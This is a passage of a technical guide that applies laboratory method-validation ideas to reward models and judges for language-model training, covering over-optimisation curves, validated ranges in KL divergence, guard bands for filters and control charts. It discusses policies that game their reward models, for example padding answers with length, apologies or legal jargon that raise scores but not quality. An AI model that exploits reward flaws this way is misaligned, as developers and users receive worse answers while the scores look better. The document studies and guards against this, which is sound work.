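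Rare, very large errors are more harmful. Suppose a reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly but gives the remaining one a bonus unrelated to quality and large enough to outweigh any difference in quality. If any candidate has the bonus, it wins, and its quality averages 0.

| Answers per prompt | Chance that none has the bonus | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98% | 1.74 |
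| 100 | 90% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.00 |

Quality now peaks and then falls back to its starting level. A validation test with 500 ordinary answers would have a 61% chance of including none with the bonus.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of the result in the table. If the errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of accepted answers eventually returns to that of unselected ones as the score required for acceptance rises. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound, average quality rises without limit.

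This danger is theoretical, and the evidence so far is mildly reassuring. When Kwa and colleagues had the reward model Starling 7B score 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, the scores were roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A sample of that size can't rule out rarer errors, but capping the reward would prevent the extreme case.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either, because errors may depend on quality. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only answers within one standard deviation of average quality have any error. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to these mediocre answers. A reward model that is noisy about mediocre answers and precise about excellent ones could therefore mislead a developer who knew only its average error.

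### Outputs unlike those tested

In chemistry, the validated range is the part of a method's concentration range that a laboratory has tested. Thompson and colleagues warn that performance may change across this range. The scatter of results usually grows with concentration, and the share of the analyte that the method recovers can differ substantially between low and high concentrations. They advise checking performance at the extremes or at a few selected levels.

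Training can push a policy outside the tested range without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer tests a reward model on answers of 50 to 800 words and finds that longer ones are usually better. If the policy learns to write 3,000-word answers, the selectivity index from the original test no longer applies, and the extra words may add reward but no quality. Gao and colleagues observed policies that wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

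Other properties can cause the same problem. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Before learned reward models became common, researchers rewarded systems for how many words their text shared with a reference text. Gehrmann recounts that this produced clumsy text with high scores, and that metrics comparing meaning instead of words greatly reduced the problem.

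Testing on more ordinary answers won't reveal such failures. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that during reinforcement learning, a reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, so its accuracy on a public benchmark may be misleading. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual procedure may miss the best policy even if the reward model is trained on unlimited answers from the starting policy. The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model with more weight on examples that resemble the current policy's outputs.

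### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Researchers usually measure a policy's distance from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained policy gives response y a probability P(y) and the starting policy gives it Q(y), then

KL = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The unit is the nat. Suppose the starting policy answers half of all questions with a list, and training raises this to 90% but changes nothing else. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. It is zero only if the two policies are identical.

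Best-of-n selection also changes the distribution of responses, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.19 nats for the best of 2, 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

Gao and colleagues used this measure in the best-known study of reward over-optimisation, which is optimisation past the point where true quality starts to fall as reward rises. Tracking true quality with human raters would have been very expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

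The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α describes the early benefit of optimisation, and β how quickly that benefit wears off. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at ln d = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning. Suppose, with invented values, that α is 0.8 and β is 0.16 for best-of-n, and that they are 0.6 and 0.24 for reinforcement learning:

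| Optimisation | KL (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 1.8 | 0.79 |
| Best of 1,400 (peak) | 6.25 | 1.00 |
| Best of 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning (peak) | 20 | 1.08 |

Picking the best of 16 answers achieves 79% of the largest gain that best-of-n can offer, with about a hundredth of the answers needed to reach that peak. Past the peak, the developer pays for more computation and gets worse answers, while the proxy's score continues to rise.

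The researchers chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data. A single question shows what the decline can look like. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. (Results for single questions are erratic, and at n = 30,000 the gold score was back up to 0.55.)

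Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extrapolation, since independent normal errors could not cause it. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimising against them helped for longer. But the gold model was also a reward model and may have shared errors with the proxies. If so, people would have seen quality fall before the gold score fell.

A similar decline occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to methods that train a policy directly on preference data, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. For best-of-n, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward has at most one peak as n increases. A developer who finds a clear decline under those conditions therefore doesn't need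 to test larger n for a second peak.

### What newer models show

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They trained the smallest proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then chose from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With M for the number of comparisons and K for the permitted KL divergence, their theory predicts that the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

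√(min(ln M, K))

Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further optimisation yields little gain, and only more preference data can help, though slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 25%. Ten times as much data would justify between 1.2 and 2.3 more nats of optimisation, depending on which of the paper's two bounds is more accurate.

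The predicted dependence on data explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest proxy's results. A formula with ln M instead of its square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes the two. It does show that the gain grows much more slowly than the amount of data.

Judges can also pass ordinary tests and then fail as rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 judges to compare short stories, either by answering directly or after writing out their reasoning. A larger judge, trained on readers' votes, was the gold evaluator. On stories written by people, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the direct judges did. But when the researchers used both kinds to train policies, the direct judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

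With a trained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's Elo rating by the gold evaluator rose to 803 and then fell to 501. Elo ratings are calculated from wins in paired comparisons, as in chess. By the end, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge had overtaken it, with a rating of 542, even though the off-the-shelf judge had agreed with the gold evaluator on only 60% of human-written pairs, compared with 83% for the trained judge.

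The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold evaluator matched readers' votes on 79% of human-written pairs, but that doesn't establish that it judged the policies' stories correctly. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. Even so, the fall from 803 to 501 is a serious reason to doubt that accuracy on human-written text is enough to approve a judge.

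### Stating a validated range in nats

These results suggest expressing a reward model's validated range as a KL divergence, for example "up to 5 nats from this starting policy". Developers often calculate this divergence during training anyway, and it increases as the policy moves away from the answers they tested. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) provides some theoretical support. It proves that the loss from optimising a proxy instead of the true reward depends on the strength of the KL penalty and the proxy's mean squared error, but assumes that proxy rewards are correct on average.

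The closest existing example of such a range is by Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. Their method uses items that several people have rated to predict how much human-rated quality will improve when a developer gives more weight to high-scoring items:

gain ≈ A × √KL + B × KL

A depends on how closely the scores follow human ratings, and B depends on whether the benefit starts to level off. When B is negative, the curve has the same form as the best-of-n curve in the 2022 study. In the example with 16 answers, A would be 1.26 and B would be zero, so a KL divergence of 0.10 would raise quality by about 0.40.

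The researchers checked these predictions only up to a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, and their method makes no prediction beyond that. At 0.10 nats, for human ratings of summaries, the average prediction error was 0.017 and the average gain was 0.215. This is good accuracy, but the range is very short. Even choosing the better of two answers, which gives a divergence of up to 0.19 nats, usually falls outside it. When they trained a small language model within the range, the gain, measured by a second reward model rather than by people, was only about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same divergence.

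There are good reasons to doubt that KL divergence alone can define a validated range:

- It depends on the method of optimisation. In the invented figures above, quality peaks at about 6 nats for best-of-n and 20 for reinforcement learning. A limit of 10 nats would be too generous for one and too strict for the other.
- It measures the size of a change, not its direction. A policy could switch from American to British spelling at a considerable cost in KL divergence and no cost in quality, while a small change aimed at a flaw in the reward model could do a lot of damage.
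- It is an average over prompts. In the training experiment by Choi, Nam and Lee, the average was 0.04 nats, but 8.7% of prompts were above the limit of 0.10.

Heavy-tailed errors make the problem with direction worse. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward has heavy tails, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays arbitrarily small. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain kind of nonsense once in a million responses, and the reward model scores it at 1,000. A policy that writes it once in 1,000 responses raises the average reward by about 1, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.006 nats.

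In one training run for legal reasoning, the policy seems to have got worse quickly at a tiny KL divergence. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the policy's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL divergence rose only from about 0.001 to 0.007. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 percentage points, and answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

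The early figures come from a small test, and the KL divergence of 0.007 may be per token, as training software often logs it. That would amount to about 2 nats over a 300-token answer, so a statement of range must say whether KL is measured per token or per answer. The example still counts against relying on a KL limit, because a developer watching only KL would have had no reason to stop.

KL divergence works best as one of several limits. Average reward could be another, since Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike at equal proxy scores than at equal KL divergence. The developer can also limit visible properties, such as length. A validated range might then be "for this policy, trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions, up to 5 nats of KL divergence per response, an average reward gain of 1.5 and 800 words". Going outside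 any of these limits would put the reward model outside its validated range.

### Samples made to pass

Chemists have also dealt with samples that people altered to pass a test. The usual tests for protein in milk measure nitrogen, which makes up a fairly constant proportion of protein. The laboratory multiplies the nitrogen by a fixed factor, 6.38 for milk, and reports the result as protein. The tests cannot distinguish nitrogen in protein from nitrogen in anything else.

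Melamine, a cheap chemical used in plastics and glues, is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so each gram reads as about 4.3 grams of protein. In China, people at milk-collecting stations diluted raw milk with water and added melamine to restore the protein reading. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) reports that by 1 December 2008 the authorities had confirmed about 294,000 cases of illness and six deaths among infants and young children. Twenty-two manufacturers had sold contaminated infant formula.

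The nitrogen test always had poor selectivity, but this mattered much more once someone had a reason to exploit it. In a case that came to light in the United States in 2007, people had deliberately added melamine to a pet-food ingredient.

After 2008, laboratories began testing directly for melamine, and several countries set legal limits, most commonly 1 milligram per kilogram in infant food and 2.5 in other food. Gossner and colleagues report that 68 countries banned or recalled suspect products. *FTIR Spectroscopy Coupled with Principal Component Analysis for Rapid Screening of Melamine*, published in 2026, explains that nitrogen tests still can't distinguish the nitrogen in protein from the nitrogen in melamine, and proposes infrared screening for melamine in rice flour. *Amino Acid Fingerprinting of Authentic Nonfat Dry Milk and Skim Milk Powder* takes the broader approach of examining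 the amino acids that make up protein.

A developer can copy both responses. Checking a policy's outputs for a known trick, such as apologies or invented citations, is like testing for melamine. The check is easy, but it won't catch a different trick. The developer can also have experts grade the outputs, which is like examining the amino acids. Expert grading measures the intended quality more directly and can expose a trick that nobody anticipated.

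The case shows that laboratories can handle samples altered to pass their tests, but may do so only after great harm. Reward models are harder to protect in one respect, because training tries thousands of variations against the same reward model and reinforces whatever scores well. But the developer, who runs the process that alters the samples, is better placed than a food inspector and can inspect that process at any step, stop it, and keep one measure of quality out of training.

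### Which tests to repeat

Tests of the machinery mostly carry over to an optimised policy. A number format or a busy server changes the rounding in much the same way whoever wrote the text. But tests whose results depend on the content of the responses need repeating:

| Test | Why ordinary answers are not enough |
|---|---|
| Bias against expert grades | Optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates |
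| Selectivity | The policy may use length, confidence or flattery more than before, or find a new interferent |
| Spread between retrained reward models | Models that agree on ordinary responses may disagree after optimisation, as Eisenstein and colleagues found |
| Ruggedness to wording and layout | An unusual style may react differently to the same small change |
| Resolution | A trained policy's answers may be more alike, so more of the gaps are too small to mean anything |
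| Coverage of the uncertainty budget | The budget has no line for errors that appear only after training |

The developer should run these tests at several distances from the starting policy, as a chemist would at several concentrations, and include extra responses from the top of the reward scale, where selection concentrates errors. Grouping rewards that are too close to tell apart, or retraining the reward model on fresh feedback, may extend the validated range. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time. The developer should still test the resulting policy after using either remedy.

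The comparison with experts matters most. Suppose physicians compare 400 pairs of medical answers, each with one answer from the starting policy and one from the trained policy, without knowing which is which. At 5 nats, the reward model scores the new answers about 1.5 higher, which predicts that physicians will prefer them 82% of the time. Physicians actually prefer them 78% of the time, and the difference is within sampling error. At 10 nats, the margin rises to 2.5 and the prediction to 92%, but physicians prefer the new answers only 64% of the time. The policy is still better than it was at the start, but it is worse than it was at 5 nats, even though the reward model scores it higher. Until the developer has tested the distances in between, the validated range should end at 5 nats.

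## Fitness for purpose: criteria for training, selection and filtering

A method is fit for purpose if the uncertainty of its results is small enough for the decision based on them. The medical answer in the uncertainty budget had a margin of 0.80 over its reference, with a standard uncertainty of 0.515. Whether that uncertainty is small enough depends on what the developer will do with the margin and how serious a mistake would be.

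### From the decision to the criterion

Eurachem's *Setting Target Measurement Uncertainty* (2018) defines target uncertainty as the largest uncertainty admissible for a specific measurement goal. A result is fit for use only if its stated uncertainty is correct and no larger than the target. A developer who omits the effect of retraining from the stated uncertainty may report a figure below the target even though the reward model is unfit for use.

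The decision has to be specified before the target uncertainty, because the target depends on it. *Setting and Using Target Uncertainty in Chemical Measurement* (Bettencourt da Silva and Williams, 2015) explains how chemists can set a target and check results against it. In an invented example for reward models, a developer will replace a chatbot only if physicians prefer the new one's answers at least 55% of the time, which corresponds to an average margin of about 0.2. For a margin of 0.2 to be at least two standard uncertainties from 0, the standard uncertainty of the average must be at most 0.1.

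Averaging over 100 prompts would bring independent errors well within this target. A shared error of 0.20 from the prompt template would remain, so the reward model would be unfit for this decision until the developer dealt with that error.

Cost and time matter as well as uncertainty. A Eurachem leaflet (2025) says that tests should be appropriate in both. A panel of physicians may judge answers better than any reward model, but it would be too slow and expensive to score a million of them.

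### Training: spread on the policy's own answers

Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still work poorly for training, because reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ enough.

The reason is easiest to see in a very simple policy that has one adjustable number for each possible response. A small training step changes the number for response y in proportion to

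P(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where P(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, and the average is over the policy's own responses. Suppose the policy writes two answers equally often. If the better one has a reward of 1 and the other 0, the change for the better one is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, the change is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The order is right in both cases, but learning starts 50 times more slowly in the second.

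Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the rewards over the responses that the policy is likely to write to a prompt. They prove that, for language models in general, the time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the first steps small, and the new proof shows that the steps cannot quickly grow. The theorem assumes exact calculations and very small steps, so it describes an idealised version of training.

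The researchers put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so a low variance on that scale isn't just a matter of units, and the developer couldn't fix it by multiplying every reward by 50. It suggests that the reward model mainly separates responses the policy seldom writes. For example, the reward model might distinguish excellent answers from terrible ones when the policy writes only decent ones.

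In their main experiment, the public reward model ArmoRM stood in for true quality and labelled all the preference data. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. These are four of the six:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
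|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They then used each reward model to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The perfectly accurate reward model improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, 0.94.

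These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them deliberately extreme, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. The advantage of a high variance may also be temporary. Early in training, some of the less accurate reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself, but with longer training the gains they produced in true quality levelled off sooner and could reverse.

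High variance is not enough either, since random numbers can also have high variance. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score. Because the model was inaccurate, true quality did not rise by as much.

The best reward model also varied from policy to policy. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to answers with a worked example and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes includes worked examples can learn from the scores, while a policy that never does gets the same score every time and learns nothing. A criterion for training should therefore specify the spread and accuracy of the scores on the current policy's responses to the training prompts.

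This seems to conflict with the advice to group rewards that are too close to tell apart, since grouping reduces the spread. Grouping does no harm if the answers in a group are equally good. The developer can check this by having experts compare answers from the same group. If the experts consistently prefer one, the groups are too wide. Counting the prompts whose answers all fall into one group is also useful, because the policy learns nothing from those prompts.

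### Selection: finding the best answer

For best-of-n selection, the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Real reward models make mistakes, but these affect the result only when they change which answer ranks first, as when the model confuses the best two of eight answers. Confusing the worst two has no effect.

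Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures success by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the chosen answer − average quality) / (quality of the best answer − average quality)

Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, with an average of 0.7425. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the judge's expected recovery is zero. A judge that picks the second-best answer has a recovery of −27% on this prompt, because 0.70 is below the average.

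The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers by Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would find acceptable, but its recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's. If every answer to a hard question is poor, a judge that scores them all low will have a higher correlation, but this doesn't help it choose among them. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so it tied on 67% of pairs.

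Asking the judge to compare two answers can reduce ties. On 7,000 pairs, this cut the tie rate from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%, though some very easy pairs inflated both recovery figures. A stricter test used four answers per prompt and accounted for the extra text the judge had to process. In that test, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. A developer should therefore test the format with the number of answers the system will choose from in use.

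The choice of test answers matters as much. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. Recalibrating the scores of five judges with a rising curve improved their overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because a rising curve keeps the answers in the same order. Calibration can make a filter's threshold more meaningful, but it won't correct a judge's poor ranking of answers.

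As a rough guide for best-of-four selection, Landesberg estimates that 25% recovery requires a within-prompt correlation of 0.17, 50% requires 0.42 and 75% requires 0.76. These estimates look slightly optimistic, since the main judge had a correlation of 0.27 but recovered less than 25%. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five judges, had a correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69%.

The reference scores are only stand-ins for quality, and the four answers came from different models or instructions. In most best-of-n systems, a single policy writes all the answers, which makes them harder to tell apart. A single-policy pilot found an overall correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the 2% is very uncertain, but the result is still a good reason to test on answers from the policy in use.

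### What a benchmark can predict

Few developers can try every available reward model, so most start with a benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to predict how well reward models perform in use. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and the Ties questions. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them. Outside the Ties questions, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt and is marked right only if it scores the one correct answer highest, so guessing yields 25% instead of the usual 50%.

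The researchers then had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from the same policy on seven tests, which included mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark scores and average test results was 0.87. This strongly supports using the benchmark to draw up a shortlist, but it is weaker support for choosing between the top few models, because the 113 models varied widely in quality and a correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained.

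The model with the highest average can also be the wrong choice for a particular subject. Skywork's V2 model based on Llama 3.1 8B led the published ranking with 84.1%, against 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on mathematics Gemini scored 89.8% and Skywork 77.6%.

For reinforcement learning, the benchmark was much less informative. Malik and colleagues trained one policy with each of 17 reward models, using the common algorithm PPO. Low-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced considerably worse policies. These reward models came from a different base model than the policy, or their preference data used different prompts from those in the policy's training.

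The researchers advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of downloading the model itself. This is consistent with the argument that a reward model has to suit its policy, though low reward variance is only one possible explanation for the poor results.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two generally good answers, only one of which covers the points the user cares about. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. In the main test, however, the models did not see the user's profile. The researchers attribute scores above 50% partly to overlap between what these users wanted and what people want in general, so the test measures personalisation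 only indirectly.

The rank correlation between the benchmark's ranking of six scalar reward models and the results of using them on a small policy was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO. For two earlier personal benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking and has a maximum of 1, the new benchmark scored 0.92 and 0.93, and the earlier ones scored between 0.66 and 0.70.

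Ma and colleagues describe the correlation as strong, but six reward models are too few to show that. If the benchmark ranked the six at random, the rank correlation would be at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Each model's accuracy in each subject is measured on hundreds of pairs and is precise to about 3 points, but adding pairs would not make up for the small number of models.

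### Filtering: limits and guard bands

A filter accepts or rejects each response separately. Inspectors do the same with manufactured goods, and OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) sets out how they should allow for uncertainty. An item is good if its true value is within the tolerance limit, but the inspector accepts it if its measured value is within the acceptance limit. The interval between the two limits is called the guard band, and the written rule for taking uncertainty into account is called the decision rule.

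The inspector can make a false acceptance, which lets a bad item through, or a false rejection, which turns a good one away. OIML calls the probabilities of these mistakes the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, after the people each mistake usually harms. Without a guard band, an item measured right at the limit has about a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of it.

Suppose a developer is collecting medical answers as training data and wants only those at least as good as the reference answer to the same prompt. The tolerance limit is then a margin of 0. The developer will tolerate a 5% risk of accepting an answer whose true margin is exactly 0. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this requires

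guard band = 1.645 × 0.515 = 0.85

The filter therefore rejects the answer with a margin of 0.80, even though that answer has a 94% chance of being better than the reference. It also rejects about 38% of answers whose true margin is 1.0, although physicians would prefer such answers to the reference 73% of the time.

Statisticians use the term operating characteristic for a curve or table that gives the probability of acceptance at each true value. The table compares this filter with one that has a standard uncertainty of 0.333 and the same 5% risk at the limit:

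| True margin | Accepted with uncertainty 0.515 (guard band 0.85) | Accepted with uncertainty 0.333 (guard band 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 44% |
| 1.0 | 62% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 99.8% |

The developer can work backwards from such a table to a target uncertainty. Suppose the filter must accept at most 5% of answers with a true margin of 0 and at least 90% of those with a true margin of 1.0. The acceptance limit must then be at least 1.645 standard uncertainties above 0 and at least 1.282 below 1.0. These two distances can add up to at most 1.0, so the target standard uncertainty is 1.0/2.927, or about 0.34.

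The original budget gives an uncertainty of 0.515, which is too high to meet the target. Averaging over four retrained models, each with new annotators, lowers it only to 0.388, which is still too high. If the developer also specifies which treatment guidelines the physicians should follow, the uncertainty falls to 0.333 and the reward model meets the target.

How many mistakes a filter makes overall also depends on what goes into it. Suppose the true margins of 1,000 answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0, so that about 692 are better than their references:

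| Filter | Accepted | Worse than the reference but accepted | Better than the reference but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty 0.515, no guard band | 672 | 58 | 78 |
| Uncertainty 0.515, guard band 0.85 | 379 | 3 | 316 |
| Uncertainty 0.333, guard band 0.55 | 482 | 2 | 212 |

The guard band excludes 55 more bad answers but also 238 more good ones. OIML gives a similar example from manufacturing. Of every 100 resistors a machine makes, 10 are outside the tolerance. Inspection with a small guard band catches nine of them but also rejects seven good ones.

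Even with a 5% risk, the share of borderline answers that the filter accepts can vary between batches, because answers in a batch can share errors. The filter will accept about 9% of the answers exactly at the limit if the template raises every margin in a batch by 0.20, and about 1% if the template lowers them by 0.20.

When a false rejection is the worse mistake, the guard band belongs on the other side of the limit. OIML's example is a speed limit of 100 km/h, enforced with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit, the police should issue tickets only for readings of at least 107 km/h. Similarly, a developer whose filter blocks a chatbot's replies may want strong evidence that a reply is bad before blocking it and leaving the user without an answer.

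The developer can also use both guard bands. The second edition of Eurachem's guide on judging compliance includes rules that allow an inconclusive result. The medical filter could accept margins above 0.85, reject those below −0.85 and send the rest to a physician. About half of the 1,000 answers above would go to the physician. If the uncertainty were 0.333, the guard bands would be narrower and about 36% would need review.

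### Would a good reward model pass the test?

An operating characteristic can also describe the validation test itself. Suppose a developer will approve a reward model for best-of-eight selection if a panel of physicians ranks its choice first or second on at least 85% of the test prompts. A good reward model would manage this on 90% of all prompts and a bad one on 80%, but either could be lucky or unlucky on a particular sample. The developer can simulate the test many times for each, or use the binomial formula:

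| Test prompts | Chance that the good model passes | Chance that the bad model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87% | 41% |
| 50 | 88% | 19% |
| 100 | 96% | 13% |
| 200 | 99% | 4% |

With 20 prompts, the test hardly protects against the bad model. If approving a bad model would be especially harmful, the developer can raise the pass mark, which works like a guard band. With 100 prompts and a pass mark of 88%, the bad model passes 2.5% of the time, but the good one passes only 80% of the time.

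The simulation should include mistakes by the panel. If the physicians' verdict is wrong on a random 5% of prompts, the good model will appear to succeed on 86% of prompts instead of 90%. With 100 prompts and a pass mark of 85%, its chance of passing falls from 96% to about two-thirds. A developer who found this out only after the test would be tempted to lower the pass mark.

After their own campaigns failed, Zhu and Zhang recommended such simulations. For reinforcement learning, the developer can simulate whole training runs on a small scale, using reward models with known flaws, and check whether the proposed criteria would have rejected those that produced bad policies.

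### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

Statistics can show how large a guard band's drawbacks are, but not whether they are acceptable. OIML describes the choice of limits as "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of missing the intended quality. Under simple acceptance, the producer and the user agree to share the risk.

The developer of a reward model usually chooses the limits alone. Developers bear most of the harm from false rejections, through lost data and slower progress, while users bear much of the harm from false acceptances. This is a reason for someone outside the training team to set the tolerable risk, or at least approve it. A hospital buying a medical chatbot could specify the tolerable risk in its contract, and the developer's engineers would work out the guard band.

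A serious objection is that nobody knows in advance how much harm a bad reward will do. A single wrong score among millions probably does none, but the same mistake repeated throughout training can change how a policy behaves with every user. Regulators have a similar problem. OIML notes that the consequences of wrong decisions in food safety and environmental protection can be hard to assess when setting a limit.

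For a filter, the developer needs only the ratio of how bad a false acceptance is to how bad a false rejection is. If the ratio is 19, the filter should accept an answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be good. The answer with a margin of 0.80 is 94% likely to be good, so accepting it is worthwhile if the ratio is below about 16. If the developer can say only that the ratio is between 4 and 99, the guard band should be between 0.43 and 1.20. The developer can send answers with margins in that range for review, because the decision to accept them depends on the unknown ratio.

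For training, even the ratio may be impossible to know beforehand, because the harm depends on what the policy learns. The developer can limit the damage by starting with a short run, having experts compare the new policy with the old one, and continuing only if the new one is better. This comparison won't catch rare failures, such as a lethal dose in one answer out of 100,000. For those, the developer needs a safeguard that does not rely on the reward model, such as a program that checks every dose against a drug reference.

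## Revalidation: when an approved reward model must be tested again

A validation shows how a reward model performed under the conditions of the test. Afterwards, the developer may hire new annotators or start scoring a different policy, and a company that hosts a judge may update its servers without telling anyone. Laboratories face similar changes. They routinely measure control samples to catch changes nobody has noticed, and they repeat part of the validation when they know something has changed.

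### Control samples and control charts

A control sample is a stable material that a laboratory measures repeatedly alongside its ordinary samples. *Handbook of Internal Quality Control* (Magnusson, Hovind and colleagues, 2026) explains how to plot the results on a control chart. The chart has a central line at the long-term mean, with warning limits two standard deviations above and below it and action limits at three. The laboratory normally withholds its results if the newest control value falls outside the action limits. It also withholds them if the newest value and at least one of the previous two lie between the warning and action limits on the same side. When nothing is wrong, these two rules raise a false alarm in about 0.54% of runs.

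Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hosted judge scores the same 50 stored answers every morning. The daily average has a long-term mean of 6.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the warning limits are 6.10 and 6.30 and the action limits are 6.05 and 6.35. If Monday's average is 6.31 and the previous two were normal, the developer can keep using the scores. If Tuesday's average is then 6.24 and Wednesday's is 6.32, the developer should stop using the scores and look for a cause.

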